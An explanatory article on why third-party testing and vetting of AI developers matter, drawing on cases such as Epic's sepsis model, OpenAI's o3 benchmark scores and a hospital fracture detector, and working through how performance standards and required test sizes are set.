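# Third-party performance testing and trusted developers as requirements for trustworthy AI

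## The two requirements and the terms they depend on

Third-party testing and developer vetting are two ways of deciding whether to rely on an AI system. In third-party testing, a body that neither made the system nor is buying it measures the system's performance against a stated standard. In developer vetting, an outside body assesses whether the company behind the system is fit to build it. Aviation, food and medicine have long had versions of both. In recent years, governments, some buyers and some AI companies have begun to treat them as conditions an AI system should meet before anyone relies on it, whether it is a narrow tool for reading scans or a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT.

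### A hospital buys a fracture detector

Suppose a hospital is considering software that flags possible broken bones on CT scans for a radiologist. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found from a survey of 2,203 American hospitals that 55% used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025, and 81% used AI of some kind. The hospital's purchasing committee needs to find out whether anyone besides the supplier has tested the software, and who the supplier is.

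Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, only partly answers the first question. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for public evidence behind the devices authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of those trials, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The 510(k) route does require some testing,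 and the count leaves out any evidence the FDA sees but does not publish, though a committee cannot read that evidence and so cannot weigh it.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, pooled studies in which researchers tested commercial products independently of the developers. On average, the products flagged 77 of every 100 patients who had a fracture and wrongly flagged 7 of every 100 who did not. The committee can compare these figures with those in the supplier's brochure, but it should hesitate to assume that they will hold at its own site. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that the accuracy of one chest X-ray product differed between centres, and could not determine why from its data.

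Marcus Schabacker, head of the American nonprofit ECRI, gave buyers similar advice in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He told them to ask who else uses a device and whether those places resemble their own, and to seek an independent assessment where they can. He also wants suppliers to disclose, in something like a nutrition label, whose data was used to develop and test the product.

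The 1,614 authorisations belong to 559 groups of manufacturers, so the committee may well be dealing with a company it has never heard of. A good test of today's version will not show whether the company checks updates before releasing them, admits faults, or keeps patients' scans secure, so somebody has to examine the company too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The committee is deciding whom and what to trust, and it is easy to confuse trust with trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trust is an attitude that one person has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the person being trusted. Ideally the two match, but often they do not. Radiologists may rely on a detector that misses a quarter of fractures, or ignore an excellent one because an older product performed poorly.

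The British philosopher Onora O'Neill based her account of auditing in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) on this difference. She argued that trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have done better to trust him less. Parents who refused the measles vaccine made the opposite mistake and put their children at risk. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

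Measuring trust therefore does little to help someone decide where to place it. O'Neill mentions a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures describe attitudes to whole professions, and those attitudes may be wrong. A supplier's claim that 400 hospitals use its product is similarly unhelpful, because those hospitals may have copied one another. Their experience is useful to the committee only if at least one of them has measured how well the product performs.

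Trustworthiness is harder to establish because anyone untrustworthy has to hide it, a difficulty O'Neill considers fundamental. In daily life people get round this by dealing with the same person repeatedly. They can't do that with a distant company and a technology they don't understand, so they need indirect evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Audits are one way to produce it. Her list also shows why the hospital has two questions. A fracture detector can be reliable or unreliable, but only its maker has honesty and motives to examine.

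O'Neill is critical of audit as she found it. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she complained that British public bodies chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure, and that hospitals and schools then worked to the indicators. She also pointed out, there and in 2009, that reported trust had fallen during the decades in which scrutiny grew. This doesn't show that scrutiny reduced trust, and she herself doubted that the polls captured whom people really relied on. Her stronger objection is that much of what auditors produce is unreadable to the outsiders who are supposed to act on it, so it gives them no reason to trust or to refuse trust. No system of checks can remove the need for trust either, because somebody has to trust the checkers.

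"Assurance" is the usual term in AI policy for evidence and argument that give an outsider justified confidence in a claim about a system or its developer. The UK government wrote of "justified trust" in its 2021 plan for an assurance industry, and its 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* described assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness. The roadmap also presents assurance as a means of raising confidence and speeding adoption. By O'Neill's standard, good assurance must also lower confidence in poor products. If a scheme's reports never put off a single buyer, that alone would be reason to doubt the scheme.

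### First, second and third parties

The terms for who carried out an assessment come from product standards. The reference document is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. It classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed.

The provider carries out first-party assessment itself or through someone acting on its behalf and under its control, such as a consultant. For example, the fracture-detection company might run its software on a thousand scans and publish the score. Second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, here the hospital. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals that had adopted machine-learning models, 70.7% said in 2024 that they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them, and 56.9% had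 looked for bias. Third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product, such as a university laboratory or a commercial testing firm.

ISO/IEC class regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties, reasoning that they represent users. People who write about AI generally treat regulators as third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the testing of unreleased models by British and American government institutes as a clear case of third-party assessment. In AI policy, then, a third party is any body that neither made the system nor is buying it, including an FDA reviewer.

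The definition does not cover payment, so a laboratory that the supplier pays can still be a third party if the supplier does not control it. People disagree about how often such laboratories are free of the supplier's control.

### From evaluation to accreditation

Five other terms describe what the assessor does. Writers on AI often use them interchangeably, although they imply different assurances. The meanings below combine the usage of Brundage and colleagues with that of ISO/IEC.

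| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring or describing the properties of a system, or of the organisation behind it | A university group runs the detector on 1,000 scans and counts the fractures it misses |
| Verification | Finding out whether one specific claim is true | The group checks the supplier's statement that a fifth of its training scans came from patients over 75 |
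| Audit | A systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria | An auditor reads the supplier's complaint files and interviews its engineers, to see whether they follow their own rules for updates |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard | A certifier issues a certificate that the supplier's information security meets the standard ISO 27001 |
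| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a testing, auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body confirms that the certifier is fit to judge information security |

"Assessment" is the general term for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. Testing is a kind of evaluation that follows a set procedure. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, an introduction from the American standards agency NIST, stress that a test yields only data. Someone must then review the data, decide whether the product meets the requirement and, if it does, sign a statement saying so. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a product as "independently tested" even if it did badly.

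When the supplier signs that final statement itself, the document is called a declaration, and the term "certification" is reserved for statements by third parties. After issuing a certificate, the certifier may repeat some of the checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the standard. ISO/IEC warn that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a buyer such as the hospital any legal guarantee.

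### Products and organisations

Some of these activities assess a product and others assess an organisation. Carnahan and Phelps treat the certification of products separately from that of management systems, meaning the way a company runs its affairs. The fracture-detection company might hold a certificate under ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management. To get it, the company had to satisfy an outside body that it has suitable procedures and follows them. The hospital cannot learn from the certificate how many fractures the software finds. A test can measure this, but its result applies only to one version of the software, on one set of scans, under the conditions of the day.

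Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part an abstraction error. The hospital would make this error if it took a high accuracy score as a sign that the supplier guards patients' data well. Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the highest level of capability. At such a company, they argue, risk arises from the digital systems, the hardware and the way people make decisions, in combination. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, before outsiders have a product to test. The systems also change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its security and its internal use of AI, and they grade audits by how much confidence each can give.

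Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to draft notes from recorded consultations. Such a tool may have more than one developer, with a small firm selling it and a frontier developer supplying the model inside it. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of the small firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong if the question is only whether the notes are accurate, because the hospital can test that on the finished tool. The argument is more persuasive when the frontier developer later alters the model, because neither the firm nor the hospital can see what has changed.

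An examiner vetting a developer may look at its working practices, as an auditor does, or at its ownership and country of origin. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

### How the idea entered AI policy

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. AI companies had already issued many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The paper asked developers to make claims precise enough for others to check, and recommended work on third-party auditing as one way to check them.

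Four years later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took up the case in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It already had a policy of testing its systems for dangerous abilities and releasing only those that passed. It argued that such policies were insufficient because each depended on the decisions of a single private company, and that general-purpose models did not fit within any one existing regulator's remit. The same model can end up in many products, each of which inherits some of its weaknesses.

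Anthropic proposed a scheme with two stages. Companies would first run a broad, fast set of automated tests on their own systems, designed to risk false alarms rather than miss a danger. Anything suspicious would then get a slower examination, probably with human experts trying to elicit the behaviour. Private firms, universities and governments would share the outside testing, with governments keeping the tests that bear on national security, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The scheme would cover only the largest systems, and Anthropic expected some form of it to become a legal requirement. Because the first stage is first-party testing, the scheme relies heavily on another part of the proposal, that trusted outsiders should audit how the companies test.

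Anthropic had a stake in the outcome because it would be subject to the rules. It conceded that it was not impartial on the related question of how to treat models that anyone can download. It also acknowledged a trade-off between accuracy and ease of testing. Tests that were easy to run but inaccurate would achieve nothing, while accurate but burdensome ones would favour companies with money. Anthropic could not supply the standard itself. It admitted in 2024 that nobody knew which tests would be appropriate, and said that the way to find out was to try some.

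Most of that proposal concerns how models behave. By January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues set out their plan for auditing, scrutiny had shifted mainly to AI companies. Over the rest of that year, state laws and company pledges in the United States came to cover outside examination of AI developers.

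## Why a developer's own account is not enough

The state laws and company pledges of 2026 start from the idea that a company's word about its own AI system is not enough to rely on. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Buyers and the public cannot see how good an AI system is before they rely on it.
2. Developers gain from favourable reports about their own systems.
3. Some of the facts that would settle whether a report is right are legitimately confidential, so developers cannot simply publish everything.
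4. Errors are costly to people who neither built the system nor bought it.
5. Outside examiners can discover things that the developer's own report leaves out.

If these claims hold, someone other than the developer should examine a system before people depend on it. A critic can accept all of this and still oppose a law requiring such an examination.

### How hidden quality drives out careful suppliers

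George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price falls again, a process economists call adverse selection.

The same could happen to fracture detectors. Suppose three kinds of supplier are equally common, and each can charge whatever a hospital expects its product to be worth.

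| Supplier | Yearly worth to a hospital | Yearly cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Middling | $70,000 | $60,000 |
| Careless | $40,000 | $30,000 |

A hospital that cannot tell careful products from middling or careless ones will pay their average value, $70,000. Careful suppliers would lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave. The average value of the remaining products is $55,000, which is less than middling suppliers spend, so they leave too. Hospitals end up with careless products at $40,000, although they would have paid $100,000 for a careful one.

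Now suppose a laboratory that hospitals trust will grade any product, and the supplier pays $8,000 per sale for the grade. Careful suppliers pay for a grade, charge $100,000 and keep $12,000. Hospitals then expect less of ungraded products, so middling suppliers also pay for a grade and keep $2,000. Careless suppliers don't pay, and hospitals correctly infer that ungraded products come from them, so voluntary testing fixes this market without any law.

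Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection in frontier AI on theoretical grounds, because a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower expense. The example exaggerates how little buyers know, since hospitals can try a product, ask colleagues about it and check its accuracy on their own patients, as many say they do. A company choosing a general-purpose model can likewise try it on its own work, but this won't show whether the developer protects the model from thieves, or whether a persistent criminal could get the model to help with a cyberattack. The less buyers can learn from trying a product, the closer the market comes to the one Akerlof described.

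### Epic's sepsis model

Developers gain from favourable reports, but it is less clear how much this distorts the figures they publish. The best evidence comes from cases where outsiders measured the same thing as the developer.

Epic Systems sells electronic records software used by many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic's information sheet gave the model's accuracy as an "area under the curve" of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

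*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) put the figure at 0.63. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at their hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis.

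Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Under Epic's definition, a model could do well partly by detecting that doctors were already worried. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

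Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, looked at whether the sepsis model was a special case. They gathered 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in which researchers tested Epic's predictive tools in working hospitals. The figures below are areas under the curve.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outside figure |
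|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure is higher in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely, and for deterioration and intensive care it is trivial. A company that simply inflated its numbers would probably have done so more evenly. Patel and colleagues suggest several innocent causes. A model may fit the few hospitals that supplied its training data too closely, patients elsewhere may differ, or medical practice may have changed since then. They add that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, in which case the true gaps are larger than those shown.

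Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Epic's own figures for the new model ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, and the outside figures ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This time the developer's account was about right, though it understated the model's performance at two of the four sites.

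The comparison has a flaw that favours the new model. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers also tested the old model on the same patients, and its performance ranged from 0.65 at one site to 0.84 at another. So the original model could match Epic's claims in some hospitals, under some definitions, but a buyer could not know whether its own hospital would be one of them.

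### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, ran the released version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10% in April 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*.

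Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's run and could only suggest reasons for the difference. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power for each question, or a different set of problems, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch AI's had 290. The different problems alone probably do not explain the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the smaller one, those answers would still give o3 a score of over 15%, even if it had failed every new problem.

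Crouse mentions another difference, that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. There is good evidence that this matters. ARC Prize, which runs a separate test of abstract puzzles, ran the December version itself and recorded 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse on the same puzzles. Although an outside tester had confirmed the December scores, they were little guide to the performance of the product that customers could buy in April.

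Training on the test problems could also have raised OpenAI's figure. FrontierMath is supposed to contain only new, unpublished problems, so that none can have appeared in a model's training data (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally promised not to train on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run the model on problems OpenAI had never seen.

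Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the test's problems and released a corrected version in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Models scored higher across the board on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI's 10% score for o3 therefore probably understated the model's mathematical ability. OpenAI's 25.2% may have been too low as well, because it came from an early version of the same test.

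### Anthropic's claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It considered the model so dangerous that it offered selected organisations up to $100 million in usage credits to find and repair flaws in their software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, with some reason, because a warning about what a model can do is also an advertisement for it.

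Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. To measure how well models exploit weaknesses, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was right on this half of the claim. Test results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, had misled some of the sceptics.

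The claim about finding weaknesses was harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

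This was a review of public evidence, and several of the scores in the index came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute did run its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also called the model a step up over earlier ones.

Outsiders are more likely to check a claim that already looks doubtful, so these cases cannot show how often developers' figures mislead. None of them provides evidence that a developer made up a number. But people reading the original announcements could not tell which figures were reliable.

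### What publication could settle

A serious objection is that if the gaps came from definitions, versions and computing power, developers may only need to publish those details. A sepsis specialist who saw Epic's definition could have objected to it without testing anything. Buyers would have known not to expect the same performance from the released model if a note beside o3's score had given the version, the computing power and the set of problems. Singh also wanted more openness, through open-source models that hospitals could easily check and switch off.

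For other claims, publishing the evidence does harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, because the details would help people defeat the safeguards. The public also can't examine models that a company keeps for its own use. In both cases, an outsider has to see the evidence without publishing it. Companies already give this kind of access to financial auditors, prospective buyers of the business and the security firms they hire to attack their networks.

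Companies could also look less hard for faults if they had to publish what they found. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, cites a software industry group's warning to this effect. The group had an interest in saying so, but companies do have this incentive. An examiner who reads the internal assessment in confidence and publishes only conclusions would reduce the problem.

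The argument from confidentiality is therefore strong for security and dangerous abilities but rather weak for the accuracy of a fracture detector. A supplier that cites secrecy when asked about such a product's accuracy deserves suspicion.

### Liability and reputation

In the example of the three suppliers, a trusted grade solved the problem because the hospital bore the consequences of its choice. Now suppose that a careless detector's mistakes cost patients $15,000 a year, and the hospital does not pay for them. The detector is worth $40,000 to the hospital and costs $30,000 to supply, so the hospital and supplier together gain $10,000 from the sale. Including the patients' losses, the total effect is a loss of $5,000. Publishing the detector's poor grade will not prevent the sale, because the hospital is content with it.

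Liability could prevent it. If patients could recover the $15,000 from the supplier, its costs would rise to $45,000 and it would stop selling, without any need for an examiner. But patients would have to discover that the software was at fault, and someone whose sepsis treatment began late is unlikely to learn that an alert should have sounded that morning. The supplier would also have to be able to pay, and after a very large accident it may not be.

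Brundage and colleagues add that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, and that some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI. They expect audits to help with both problems by giving courts a recognised practice to judge against and insurers the data to set a price. If they are right, outside testing makes liability work better, so liability is a poor argument for leaving testing out.

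Reputation works as a check on developers only if customers hear about bad products and can leave. The Michigan study's well-publicised bad result was not enough to retire Epic's original sepsis model. In August 2025, four years after that study and three years after Epic released the better version, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, according to Wong and colleagues. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had the new one. Those that kept the original may have been put off by the work of switching, since Epic recommends adjusting the new model to each customer with data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The old model may also have performed well for some of them.

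### What people say and what they do

Supporters of outside testing often add that it would make people more willing to use AI. Opinion surveys can show that people say this, but not that they would act on it, because respondents who favour independent testing have not had to choose between a tested product and a cheaper untested one.

Experiments in which people choose between products with and without a certification label come closer to measuring behaviour. To meet O'Neill's standard, such an experiment would have to include certified products with mediocre results and measure whether people trust those less. If participants prefer any labelled product, whatever its results, careless suppliers will want labels as much as careful ones do.

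The history of Epic's model offers some evidence of behaviour, although there is no comparison group. Hundreds of hospitals installed the original, and many kept it after outsiders found that it performed poorly. Epic released a revision the year after the Michigan study, and Wong and colleagues write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. Epic may already have been planning the change. If it was not, the outside test affected Epic more than it affected many of its customers, and patients benefited whether or not anyone's trust had changed.

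### Whether outsiders can do better

In 2024, NTIA thought self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. It acknowledged that companies have better access than outsiders to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation was then more mature than external evaluation.

The o3 case gives the objection more weight than its defenders might expect. If the model performed better with OpenAI's software than with Epoch AI's, then Epoch AI underestimated what it could do. Such an error is harmless in a mathematics test, but it would be dangerous in a test meant to show that a model could not help with an attack, because a clumsy tester would wrongly report that the model was safe.

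Outside testers can also contribute knowledge and comparisons that a developer lacks. The Michigan researchers knew less than Epic about the model but more about which definition of sepsis is useful on a ward. Epoch AI could compare Mythos Preview with rival companies' models on a single scale. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues also warn of groupthink inside companies and of pressure on safety teams to approve a product in time for its launch.

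Outside testing is useful if the testers make different mistakes from the developer and have less reason to overlook the developer's faults, even if they are no better at testing in general. This is a reason to add an outside examination to the developer's own, not to replace one with the other.

### A useful practice or a legal requirement

Critics of compulsory testing say that it delays useful products and favours large companies. The sepsis model illustrates the first complaint. If the law had required a test in several hospitals before any sale, buyers might have learned in 2018 how much the original's performance varied between them. But the same law could have held up the 2022 version, which beat the original at every site in the study by Wong and colleagues. If the new version had needed to wait for that study's results, hospitals would have been left with the worse model until February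 2026.

Much of that delay was avoidable. Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems, supplied data on 54,420 visits from only two months of use. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff, so that a bad alert can't put patients at risk. A rule that required a few months of silent running would be much less burdensome than one that required a published study.

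The complaint about large companies is mostly about fixed costs. Suppose the laboratory charges $400,000 a year to grade a product. A careful supplier with 50 hospitals pays $8,000 per hospital, as in the earlier example. One with 20 hospitals pays $20,000 per hospital, which is its entire profit, so it has to close even though its product is good. Anthropic proposed limiting the rules to the largest systems, which would spare small developers. It also wanted few compulsory tests, noting that regulations tend to accumulate and are hard to remove.

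An exemption for small companies makes sense for frontier AI if the most serious dangers come from the most capable models, which are expensive to build. It makes much less sense in medicine, where a small company's tool for detecting fractures can miss as many per patient as a large company's. A public subsidy for testing or a shared test set would protect small medical suppliers with less risk to patients than an exemption.

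Brundage and colleagues warn that if audits are voluntary and only some developers submit to them, the responsible ones bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the rest. Careful suppliers in the detector example profited from paying for a grade because hospitals will pay extra for a detector that serves them better. Few customers will pay extra for a chatbot that is less likely to help a stranger attack a power station, since the benefit goes mainly to other people.

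The argument supports a legal requirement for testing where most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer and seller and a workable test exists. Anthropic similarly reserved compulsory tests for areas where companies have poor incentives to govern themselves and the safety gain outweighs the burden. Where buyers bear the consequences and can understand the test results, they can demand testing themselves, so the argument supports it only as a useful practice.

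Even a justified requirement has to take the right form. If the law only required developers to have their products tested and publish the results, the hospital in the example could still buy the careless detector. To prevent that, the law would have to require products to pass the test, which means someone must set a pass mark. A medical regulator could set one for missed fractures, but nobody has yet agreed on one for many of the dangers of frontier models. For now, a law can require developers to admit examiners and publish the examiners' conclusions, but it can't sensibly make every sale depend on a score.

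## What a performance standard says and what a test can show

A pass mark is only one part of a performance standard. A buyer who reads that a product scored "at least 95%" also needs to know 95% of what, on which cases, and how much of the result was luck. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report on critical software, observes that no system is dependable in every respect or under all conditions. A claim of dependability is therefore useful only if it is explicit.

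A usable standard has five parts:

- the property, meaning what the system must do or avoid
- the population and conditions, meaning the cases it must handle and the circumstances in which it handles them
- the measure that turns results into a number
- the threshold, or worst acceptable value of that number
- the confidence a tester must have that the system meets the threshold

### Making "safe for triage" testable

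Suppose the supplier of the fracture detector says its software is "safe for triage". In a radiology department, triage means deciding whose scan the radiologist reads first. No test could confirm or refute the claim in this form.

The hospital first has to work out what "safe" means for this software. A radiologist will eventually read every scan and make the diagnosis, so the harm comes when the software fails to flag a fracture and the patient waits behind people with nothing broken. So "safe" means that the software rarely leaves a fracture unflagged.

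The standard also has to describe the population. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, want this description to be precise enough that someone who had no part in the development could use it to collect random cases one at a time. For medical software, they would include the scanner's specification, how staff position the patient, and patients' ethnicity. The hospital might write "adults who have a CT scan of the spine in our emergency department, on either of our two scanners, analysed by version 4.2 of the software at its default setting". A thousand scans that the supplier chose because they looked representative would not meet the requirement, because they were not collected at random.

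The choice of measure can hide a problem. If one scan in ten shows a fracture, software that misses a fifth of all fractures does so on only 2% of scans, so the supplier could truthfully say that it misses no fractures on 98% of scans. The hospital should instead measure the share of patients with fractures whom the software misses. It must also specify who decides whether a patient has a fracture, perhaps two specialists who have not seen the software's output. For other systems, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests measuring failures per hour if the system controls a dangerous process continuously, and failures per demand if it acts only in an emergency, as a reactor's shut-down system does.

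The threshold should depend on the risk. If a radiologist reads the unflagged scans within the hour, missing a fair number of fractures does little harm. But if those scans wait until morning, a patient with an unstable spine could be paralysed. Say the hospital decides to accept one missed fracture in ten. The average product in the 2026 meta-analysis missed 23 in 100 and would fail, so the hospital must either find a better product or shorten the wait. The hospital also needs to set a limit on false alarms, because software could otherwise pass by flagging every scan.

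The claim still needs a confidence level. A product that misses exactly one fracture in ten would still find all of the first ten about 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that a product misses fewer than that. Adding a requirement of 95% confidence gives a claim that a laboratory can test: "At its default setting, version 4.2 leaves unflagged fewer than one in ten adults with a spinal fracture scanned in this emergency department, with 95% confidence."

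A product can still pass its test and be useless if the hospital chose the wrong property to test. For example, the hospital's radiologists may ignore the product's flags. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "validation" for checking that a system solves the right problem for its user. It also notes that some properties have no agreed measure. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but two clinicians can disagree about whether the same explanation of it is good.

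### How many clean results are enough

The number of cases follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the system fails on any one trial. It then passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a system exactly at the limit would get through without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

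(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of one in ten, the answer is 29 patients with fractures. For one in 1,000 it is 2,995 trials, and for one in 10,000 it is 29,956. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3 divided by *p*.

All this assumes that the system never fails during the test. If the tester is willing to accept one failure, the probability of seeing either none or one must be no more than 5%:

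(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Failures accepted | Trials to show fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 46 | 4,742 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 61 | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a laboratory plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,742 so that the system might pass under the next row. A system exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

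A good system can also fail the test. If a product's true failure rate is one in 10,000, ten times better than a limit of one in 1,000, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A supplier that is confident in its product therefore has reason to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

If the supplier repairs the fault after a failure, the earlier clean results no longer count in full. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might be. They think testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired software runs for a long time without trouble.

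### Failures too rare to test for

These numbers are manageable for most hospital products but become infeasible when a failure must almost never happen. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours, on average, between failures. A tester would wait more than a million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten.

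The requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also conclude that an observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To expect it to last a million hours after the same test, the observer would practically have to believe that it could before the test began. That belief needs other evidence, perhaps the developer's record.

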